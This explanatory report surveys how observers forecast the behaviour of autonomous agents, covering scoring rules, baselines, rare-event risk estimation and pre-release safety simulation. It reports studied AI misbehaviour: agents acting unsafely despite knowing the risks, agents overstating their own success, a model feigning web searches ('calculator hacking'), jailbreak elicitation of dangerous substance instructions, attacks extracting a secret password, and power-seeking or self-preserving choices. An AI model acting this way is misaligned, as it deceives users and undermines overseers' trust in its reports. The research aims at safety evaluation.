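# How observers predict the behaviour of autonomous agents in changing environments

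## What it means to predict an agent

Predicting an autonomous agent means forecasting, from outside, what a system that chooses its own actions will do. Pedestrians do this with driverless cars, shift managers with warehouse robots, companies with agents built on language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots), and armies with weapons that select their own targets. Few of these observers can read the system's code, and for many modern systems reading it would help them little. They rely on how the system has behaved before, what it is visibly doing now, and what they suppose it is trying to achieve. They gather this evidence under particular conditions, but streets, weather, tasks and software change. The central question of the subject is which forecasts stay accurate after such changes, and why.

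A prediction target is what an observer forecasts about an agent: an exact action, a kind of action, an outcome, or something the agent will not do. For example, when a delivery robot approaches a stretch of pavement blocked by roadworks, a bystander could predict the exact path it will take around the barrier, or only whether it will stop. She could also predict whether the parcel will reach its address, or that the robot will not hit anyone on the way.

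The exact path is the hardest to predict. If she can predict each small turn with 95% confidence, and the turns are independent, her chance of getting twenty in a row right is about 36%. She doesn't need that detail to predict the parcel's arrival, because many paths lead to the same door. The prediction "It will not hit anyone" is true on nearly every trip, so anyone can get an excellent record by repeating it, but we can learn almost nothing from that record about the rare trip on which it is false.

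A forecast also has a time horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches. Longer horizons usually make forecasting harder. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines safeguards that simulate the consequences of a language-model agent's actions before it takes them. Across seven models and two test environments, the simulations were not reliable enough, and their safety forecasts became substantially worse at longer horizons. But the target can matter more than the horizon. Whether the parcel arrives within the hour may well be easier to predict than where the robot's front wheel will be in ten seconds.

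A strong chess program is a clear example of an agent that is predictable in one respect but not in another. A novice cannot forecast its moves, because if he could always name its next move, he could play those moves himself and be as strong as the program. Yet he can forecast the result of his own game against it with near certainty. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the same thing in human affairs, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. He wrote that some patterns are very robust, "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". The program's win is such a pattern, because the program adjusts its moves to whatever the novice tries. For this reason, forecasts of outcomes should survive a change of conditions better than forecasts of actions, at least while the agent is competent in the new conditions too.

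### The basic terms

In this report, an agent is a system that chooses actions in response to its surroundings without step-by-step human direction. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which also requires an agent to use feedback from the world to adapt how it acts. That would exclude a robot running fixed software. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) traces a long disagreement between authors with a looser definition, who count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, and others who hold that a thermostat only behaves as if it were one. The same disagreement now extends to language models. Someone who only wants a good forecast doesn't need to settle it, because a thermostat behaves the same way whether or not it counts as an agent.

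The observer is the person or machine that makes the forecast, without access to the agent's inner workings. The baseline is the record of how the agent, or agents like it, behaved under known conditions, for example the robot's last five hundred trips. A signal is something observable now that helps predict what the agent will do next, such as the robot slowing down or turning its wheels. A shift is a difference between the conditions behind the baseline and those in which the observer uses the forecast. If the robot met no roadworks on those five hundred trips, the barrier is a shift. There are several kinds of shift, and they reduce the forecast's accuracy in different ways.

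Predictability is how well a given observer can forecast a given target. Calling an agent predictable makes little sense without saying who is predicting it and in what respect.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose the robot makes 100 trips and fails to deliver on 20 of them. Forecaster A gives a 90% chance of failure to each of the 20 trips that go on to fail, and 60% to each of the 80 that succeed. Forecaster B knows only that one trip in five fails, and gives every trip a 20% chance of failure. Which forecaster is better?

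Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no forecasts that come true. If we count any probability above 50% as a prediction of failure, A predicts failure on every trip and is right 20 times. B never predicts failure and is right 80 times, but misses all 20 failures.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the chance that the forecaster gives a random case where the event happened a higher number than a random case where it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Forecaster A has an AUC of 1 because it gave every failing trip a higher number than every successful one.

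Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. A is very poorly calibrated, because A gave 80 trips a 60% chance of failure and none of them failed.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. For A it is (20 × 0.1² + 80 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.29, and for B it is (20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.16.

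| Score | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with a 50% cut-off | 20% | 80% |
| AUC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average gap between stated probability and observed frequency | 50 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.16 |

B scores better than A on three of the four lines, but B's forecasts are nearly useless to a dispatcher who has time to check 20 trips a day, so she should use A's. An insurer who wants to price the risk should not use A's numbers without correcting them first. Anyone with a record of outcomes can easily do this by replacing "60%" with a number near zero and "90%" with a number near one. No similar correction would help B, whose forecasts contain no information to recover. However, the correction to A's numbers is based on old trips and may be wrong for new ones.

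Real predictors show the same split. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models were typically badly calibrated when asked for the probability of an event in individual cases. They were more accurate when their answers were more extreme, so a user could still tell when to ignore them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked AI agents that had finished a task to estimate whether they had succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77% when the true figure was 22%.

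People are not obviously better at predicting AI systems. *Predictable artificial intelligence*, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, reports experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which ordinary users forecast when an AI would succeed. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.25, roughly what they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. A calibrated predictor would score 0.15. The users judged the AI as they would a person, so they lost trust in it after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question.

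### Physics, design, or beliefs and desires

An observer still needs a way to estimate the probabilities. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways, which he called stances, using the example of a person playing against a chess computer.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This always works in principle, but a computer has far too many relevant physical variables for anyone to calculate, so people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with a simple cause, such as a machine that doesn't respond because it is unplugged. Dennett adds that only this stance can predict a malfunction. A bystander who notices that the delivery robot's wheels have no grip on the ice is using the physical stance.

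The design stance requires the observer only to know what the parts are for and to assume that they work. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, repeats the example of a traveller who sets a motel alarm clock and wakes to it without thinking about its mechanism. If the bystander knows from the robot's manual that it brakes for any obstacle within a metre, she can predict that it will brake, but she will be wrong if mud covers the sensor. The design may also be too complicated for her to follow. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their own designers to predict this way.

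That leaves the intentional stance, in which the observer attributes to the system goals and information about its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever is most reasonable given both. If a robot is trying to reach an address and its cameras have registered a barrier, the observer expects it to look for a way round. This requires no knowledge of wiring or code, but it assumes that the system is well designed, and Dennett acknowledges that the predictions are precarious. The observer may be wrong about the goals or the information, or these may not single out one best action. The observer may also be worse than the agent at finding the best action, as a novice is when predicting a stronger chess player's moves. A design flaw may also make the agent do something senseless, which the observer cannot foresee from the intentional stance. For example, a robot whose map lacks the side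 street may wait at the barrier until someone intervenes.

An agent can also know something and fail to act on it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* found this in tests where language-model agents first described risks and then carried out tasks.

The 2025 paper reports that the agents passed more than 98% of the tests of risk knowledge, but only 4.8% to 25.6% of the tests that required them to act safely. An observer who predicted that the agents would avoid actions they knew to be dangerous would usually have been wrong.

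Observers use the intentional stance mostly because it takes little effort. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) describes it as more prone to error than the other two stances, but far less effort for what it explains. *Agents and Devices* (2018) illustrates this trade-off with three cases from Dennett's later work. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" gains nothing, because one still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do that directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if cold, start heating" and "it tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple. For the Go-playing network in AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is four words. That description can be useful even if the network doesn't really want anything, since Dennett claimed in 1971 only that attributing beliefs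 and desires to some systems lets us predict them when no other method is manageable.

The stances also differ in how well they predict behaviour in new conditions. A prediction from design holds as long as the designers provided for the situation. A prediction from goals can hold even in situations that nobody provided for, because the goal stays the same while the actions change, but it depends on the agent being able to pursue the goal there. An observer who has neither the manual nor a good guess at the goals can still predict from past behaviour. Dennett notes that when a person keeps defying intentional predictions, we can use accumulated evidence about how that person responds and treat those response patterns as a kind of design. A bystander who has watched the robot stop at forty barriers can predict its behaviour in the same way.

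### Forecasting success instead of behaviour

Zhou and colleagues propose that, for most purposes, observers should predict a few measurable results, which they call validity indicators, instead of an agent's full behaviour. Passengers in a self-driving car, for example, need to know whether they will arrive safely, but not every turn of the wheel. Success and safety are the obvious indicators, but fairness, energy use or response time would also do.

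Their reason is partly about uncertainty, which can be aleatoric (irreducible randomness) or epistemic (due to the observer's limited information or methods). If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecaster says 70% and averages a Brier score of 0.21, which no further study of the coin's record will lower. Full behaviour on a journey depends on every other car and pedestrian, so it contains a lot of this randomness. Safe arrival contains less, though a sudden swerve by another driver can still make the forecast wrong.

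They illustrate the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars, all of which succeed on 62.5% of journeys. Car A fails on winding roads and car B in fog, so one fact about the journey is enough to forecast either. Cars C and D need both facts. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in fog or bends, and an average of 62.5% is nearly all an ordinary observer can offer. The paper turns this into a definition of unpredictability:

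Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here V is the validity indicator, v is its actual value, i is the task, s is the system and u is the user. The predictor p̂ maps i, s and u to a probability, and S is a penalty such as the Brier score. F is the set of predictors that the observer has the resources to build. Q is the smallest average penalty the observer can achieve, so the same car can have a low Q for a company with years of data and a high Q for a pedestrian.

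Simple predictors can forecast an agent's success well. In a competition where AI agents navigated small virtual arenas, forecasting each agent's success from its own average gave a Brier score of 0.176. Adding three facts about the task (the reward's size, distance and position) lowered the score to 0.154, and using every recorded feature only improved it to 0.148. Researchers also trained a small model to forecast when versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, would fail at reformatting messy data. By refusing tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on the tasks they accepted.

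An imperfect system is usable if its operator can refuse to run it where it is likely to fail. Zhou and colleagues use the term "validity envelope" for the set of conditions in which a system is predictably good enough, and an operator who knows the envelope can keep the system inside it. A less capable agent can therefore be the better choice. Suppose one delivery robot fails on 10% of trips for no visible reason, and another fails on the 20% of trips made in heavy rain. The second robot's owner can avoid failures by paying for a human courier whenever it rains heavily, while the first robot's owner cannot tell which trips will fail. The second robot is cheaper overall if a failure costs more than twice as much as a courier. A collision with a child clearly meets that threshold, though a late pizza may not. In the arena competition, an entrant called Juohmaru was weaker than one called Sparklemotion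 but much easier to predict, so an operator who weighs both qualities could prefer Juohmaru.

Predictability cannot be the only aim, since a robot that always fails is perfectly predictable. Predictability is also easy to measure badly. Zhou and colleagues discuss a program that sends customer complaints to one of five departments at random, and put the predictability of its success at 0.20. But they define predictability as the accuracy of the best forecast of whether the program will be right, so the figure should be 0.80, because forecasting "wrong department" every time would be correct for 80% of complaints.

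The larger worry is whether an envelope estimated from old data still holds when conditions change. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers some evidence from two predictors of whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly. One was a language model trained further on past results. The other was a simpler statistical model that used ratings of what each question demands on 18 scales, such as knowledge and quantitative reasoning. On familiar kinds of task they ranked questions about equally well, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.839, but the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 4.3 percentage points for the language model and 1.1 for the simpler one. On kinds of task absent from their training, the AUCs fell to 0.788 and 0.810, and the gaps widened to 7.5 and 2.2 points. Both predictors kept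 most of their ability to rank questions, and the one using demand ratings lost less of it. However, this was a fairly gentle shift, because the models being forecast had not changed.

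## What a record of normal behaviour tells an observer

A bystander who has watched a delivery robot stop at forty barriers has an individual baseline, a record of how that particular agent behaves. If she knew only other robots of the same make, she would have to use a population baseline, a record of how such agents usually behave. A population baseline can be very large and is available before the agent has done anything, but it misses whatever is unusual about that agent. An individual baseline is specific to the agent, but it is empty until the observer has seen the agent act.

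An observer can combine them. Suppose robots of this make stop at 80% of barriers on average, and a new one has met two barriers and stopped at one. Its own record gives a rate of 50%, but two barriers are weak evidence. A standard solution is to treat the population's average as if it were m extra observations of this robot:

estimate = (m × population rate + k) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of barriers the robot has met and k is the number of those barriers at which it stopped. As n grows, the robot's own record outweighs the population's.

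The right value of m depends on how much the robots' stopping rates vary. If μ is their average stopping rate and v is the variance of their individual rates, then m = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1. This is exact if the individual rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling rates between 0 and 1. For example, m is about 8 if individual rates typically differ from the average by about 13 percentage points, and 99 if they typically differ by only 4.

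| The robot's own record | Estimate if robots vary widely (m = 8) | Estimate if robots are nearly identical (m = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| No barriers yet | 80% | 80% |
| 1 stop at 2 barriers | 74% | 79% |
| 20 stops at 40 barriers | 55% | 71% |
| 200 stops at 400 barriers | 51% | 56% |

After 40 barriers, an observer who knows that the robots vary widely should rely mostly on this robot's record. If the observer knows instead that the robots are nearly identical, they should still expect this one to stop 71% of the time, and might suspect that those 40 barriers were unusual.

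The formula assumes that the robot's own rate stays the same. A software update could make the old observations misleading, and noticing this is a separate problem. The observer also has to decide which agents count as "such agents". Make is an obvious choice for robots. Agents built on language models are harder to group, because two of them can share a model but have different instructions and control code, or share instructions but run on different models.

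### Predicting an unfamiliar bargaining agent

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested both kinds of baseline on agents that bargain in natural language. In the bargaining game, two agents divide a sum of money. One proposes a split and sends a message, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection they swap roles, and in most versions the money loses value with each round. In a related negotiation game, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of a single item.

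The population baseline came from 13 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had played about 64,000 games under identical instructions. The researchers tried to predict 91 agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. The students had to use Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, two of Google's smaller models, but wrote their own prompts, control logic and fallback rules. The agents in the population therefore differed only in the underlying model, while the students' agents differed mainly in the prompts, logic and rules added to it. The 91 agents were less varied than 91 separate designs would be, because they came from 34 teams and the researchers counted each team's version at each stage of the competition separately. The accept-or-reject results for bargaining cover 72 of the agents.

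The predictor received 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 past games of the agent in question, along with up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 language models, but never the agent's prompt or code. Each decision was a row in a table, containing the state of the game (such as the round and the offers so far), a numerical summary of the messages, and a marker for which agent was deciding. The row also included the internal activations of a small language model that had read the exchange up to that point, but not that model's own prediction of the decision. A general-purpose model for tabular data then made the forecast.

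With no past games, the best version of the predictor had an AUC of 0.666 for predicting whether a bargaining agent would accept an offer. The AUC rose to about 0.72 with two games, 0.75 with four and 0.79 with eight, and reached 0.831 with 16. Each doubling of the record added roughly 0.04, so the first few games improved the predictions much more per game than the later ones.

To find out which information mattered, the researchers removed one part of the table at a time. These are the AUCs for accept-or-reject decisions with 16 past games:

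| Information available | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Without the state of the game | 0.778 | 0.615 |
| Without the agent's identity | 0.779 | 0.817 |
| Without the small model's activations | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Without the summary of messages | 0.833 | 0.815 |

Removing the marker that identifies the agent leaves its 16 games in the table, but the predictor can no longer tell which rows belong to it. In bargaining, this lowered the score about as much as removing the state of the game did. The score of 0.779 was still far above the 0.666 achieved with no past games, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the marker. One possible reason is that the student agents played only ten versions of the bargaining game, while the 13 language models had played 384. The agent's past games would then have been the closest match to the new ones even without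 the marker. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about the conditions the agent plays in rather than about the agent itself.

In negotiation, the state of the game mattered a great deal more than the agent's identity, which hardly mattered. The population baseline was also much better there. One version of the predictor had an AUC of 0.808 before seeing any of the agent's games and only 0.852 after seeing 16. Different agents probably respond to a given price in similar ways, so an individual baseline adds less.

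Shapira and colleagues also predicted the size of an agent's next offer. With 16 past games, the typical error on a $10,000 split was $552 without the small model's activations and $473 with them. Both predictors had the same number of games, so this 14% reduction came from a better description of each situation. The full predictor explained about half of the variation in bargaining offers with no past games and about two thirds with 16.

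A simpler approach is to show a large language model the same past games and ask what the agent will do next. When the researchers tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16 past games, its AUC was about 0.77 in bargaining and 0.785 in negotiation, 0.06 to 0.07 below the best predictor. Its forecasts of bargaining offers were less accurate than predicting the average offer every time. However, the researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. When they switched it on in a small trial with five agents per game, the AUC with 16 past games rose from 0.733 to 0.806 in bargaining but fell from 0.720 to 0.642 in negotiation. The tabular predictor scored 0.881 and 0.750 on the same cases. Five agents are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and a newer model might well do better.

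The experiment randomly split each agent's record into past games and games to be predicted, so the agent was the same in both. It measured how quickly an individual baseline becomes useful, but not how long it stays useful.

### How people extrapolate from a single answer

People rarely have thousands of recorded decisions to consult, and usually form an opinion of an AI system after trying it a few times. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people form these opinions. It uses the term "human generalization function" for the step from seeing a model answer one question, rightly or wrongly, to a belief about whether it will answer a different question correctly.

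They measured it with an online survey. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Participants didn't revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and showed participants more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

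People revised their beliefs in fairly regular ways. On 492 new pairs of questions, BERT's predictions of whether people would change their estimate had an AUC of 0.81. The AUC was 0.60 for a predictor that knew only whether the model had answered the first question correctly, and 0.64 for GPT-4 given ten examples. Mistakes also affected people's beliefs more than successes did. For random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

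These generalizations fail when a model's abilities aren't correlated the way a person's are. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered a question about how saving changes with income, and participants became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle, but failed another with almost the same wording. A person who could solve the first puzzle could solve the second. Participants seem to have used a human population as their baseline. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, users likewise judged an AI as they would judge a person.

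A more capable model can do worse in practice if its successes lead users to trust it on tasks it fails. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who works out that the first model is only good for arithmetic will use it only for that and get no errors. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, and will then get wrong answers to every question on single-variable calculus.

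They looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT's predictions in place of human beliefs. Their measure rewards confidence in a model's correct answers and doubt about its wrong ones. For users who would rely on a model whenever they were at least 50% confident in it, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the others scored between 0.466 and 0.528. For users who needed 99% confidence because mistakes would be very serious, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392.

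That last difference is tiny and, with 500 sampled pairs of questions, could well be chance. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. The scores imply that the simulated users were about 62% confident in GPT-4 on questions it got wrong, and about 61% confident in Alpaca. It is safer to conclude that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of Alpaca, a far weaker model. Both models date from 2023, and the researchers expected people's generalizations to change as they learned more about what language models can do.

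### What a clean record proves

For some agents, the most important prediction is that they will not do a certain thing. Suppose an agent that manages files has completed 3,000 tasks without deleting anything it should have kept. How confident can its owner be that it will complete the next million without making that mistake?

If the agent has the same chance p of a wrongful deletion on every task, and the tasks are independent, then the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5% and solve:

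(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So 3/n is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. For 3,000 clean tasks the bound is 1 in 1,000, which allows up to 1,000 wrongful deletions in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but the owner can't establish that from the record. To lower the bound to one deletion in a million uses, the owner would need three million clean tasks.

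The difference between a clean record and one with a single failure is also smaller than it looks. If the agent had made one wrongful deletion in those 3,000 tasks, the same kind of calculation would give an upper bound of about 4.7/n, or roughly 1,600 deletions in a million uses.

The bound holds only if future tasks come from the same mix as the past ones and the agent hasn't changed. If the agent never handled a shared folder in the 3,000 tasks, the bound doesn't apply to shared folders. The tasks must also be independent, so running the same ten tasks 300 times each gives much less evidence than running 3,000 different ones. Finally, someone must notice every wrongful deletion, and the agent must not behave differently because it is in a test.

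Pooling the records of many agents helps only somewhat. If 1,000 robots each have 3,000 clean trips, the bound for the average robot is one failure in a million trips. But the bound for any particular robot, based on its own record, is still 1 in 1,000, and one faulty machine could easily go unnoticed in the pooled record. Pooling makes more sense for copies of one language model with the same instructions, because they are nearly identical.

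Language models have so many users that even very small probabilities matter. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from real users would contain about a hundred. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate above 1 in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

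### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how close each pass came to being a failure. A language model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that it refuses once may succeed on another attempt. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict this quantity from a small number of attempts. A harmful prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. An observer who knows these small chances therefore knows much more than one who knows only that every prompt failed the first time.

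Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that are absent from the test by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by repeating the prompt many times. Calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word takes much less computation, but the developer has to make those probabilities available.

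They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the theory suggests that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line, so the researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

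In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst one by a constant proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the forecast is:

| How rare the prompt is | Elicitation probability | Source |
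|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A developer who saw only refusals in the test would learn from this that the worst of a million prompts will probably succeed about once in fifteen attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining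 forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands. Most of these large errors were for probabilities so small that the absolute error was under 0.02.

A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also erred more often in the dangerous direction, underestimating the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. The extreme-value method had a larger advantage in forecasting how often prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability, where its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with between 3.3 and 4.0 for the bell curve. It also did better in most tests of whether models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, although those tests used artificial multiple-choice questions.

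The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and their prompts always came from the same source. The researchers did not study users who change their prompts after seeing how the model responds.

Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the method on real users' prompts that had been labelled toxic. They used one set of these prompts to forecast the highest probability that any prompt in a larger set would lead a model to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

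They trace such errors to three causes. Chance affects which prompts end up in the test, and with the usual settings this tends to make the forecast too high. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, which can push the forecast either way. Most seriously, the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that the deployment contains, which makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The ordinary prompts carried little information about how the model would respond to an optimised attack, so no method of fitting the line can make up for the missing attacks.

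This may explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. They generated all the prompts for each substance with a single instruction to another language model, so the prompts were probably much more alike than real users' prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the agent instead of the forecasting method. They train the model further so that the straight line fits its highest scores. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Making an agent more predictable can also make it less safe. When they trained without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. An outside observer who cannot retrain the model cannot use this approach.

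Other methods deliberately make failures more common and then correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, which produces harmful answers much more often. Each harmful answer is then weighted down by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would only show that the rate is probably below 6 in 1,000. But the method requires access to the model's inner workings.

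*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event in several easier steps, using only prompts and responses. To estimate the chance of an extremely long response, for example, the researchers could first find the length that one response in ten exceeds. They would then vary the prompts behind those longer responses, find the length that one in ten of the new responses exceeds, and repeat. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They applied the method to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 responses. Their prompts are sequences of word fragments chosen by a random procedure, so they don't resemble what users type. The researchers say the results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often the behaviour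 occurs in real use.

### Forecasting a new version from the old one

Developers replace language models every few months. A new model has no record with real users on the day of its release, so the obvious population baseline is the behaviour of its predecessors. The simplest forecast is that every kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as it was in the earlier ones.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took real conversations between users and the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was the share of these replies that contained it. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of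 misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

The simulation's forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better on average than assuming that the old rates would continue. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only three of the nine whose rates changed less. The old rates were a good forecast for the kinds of misbehaviour that changed little, but nobody knows before the release which kinds those will be.

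The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own deployment, so that only the simulated environment differed from reality. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers calculate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users' conversations had changed little between versions, and the main problem was that the simulation did not accurately reproduce the software around the model.

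Outside observers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An older record from different users was therefore still useful for these common kinds of misbehaviour.

Simulations are unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. If a failure depends on a tool that the old model didn't have, it may not appear no matter how many old conversations the developer replays.

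## Predicting from attributed goals and beliefs

A record of past behaviour does not show what an agent does in conditions it has never met. Suppose a delivery robot has used Mill Lane on its last 200 trips to a school, and this morning roadworks close the lane. An observer who simply extends the record would predict Mill Lane again, which is now impossible, but one who thinks the robot is trying to reach the school can predict that it will take the next shortest route, although nobody has seen it do so.

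Even infants seem to predict behaviour this way. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) describes experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues in which infants watched a coloured circle "jump" over an obstacle to reach another object. After the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it went straight to the object, which suggests that the old movement now surprised them. Infants who had seen the circle jump with no obstacle in its way looked equally long at both movements.

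Predicting an agent's behaviour from its goals and beliefs requires three assumptions: the agent's goal stays the same when conditions change, the agent acts on its beliefs about its surroundings, and the observer can work out both the goal and the beliefs. Any of these can be wrong. A delivery robot's operator may have given it a new address overnight. The robot may detect a barrier and drive at it anyway. Or it may sensibly avoid a side street that its map wrongly marks as closed, which will puzzle an observer who doesn't know what the map shows.

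### Inferring a goal from actions

Observers usually have to infer the goal from what the agent does. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the agent act. P(actions | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two probabilities for each possible goal and scales the results to add up to 100%. All of these probabilities also depend on the surroundings, since a detour around a wall can suggest a different goal than the same detour across open ground.

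To calculate P(actions | goal), the observer needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goals. The usual one is that it is roughly rational:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

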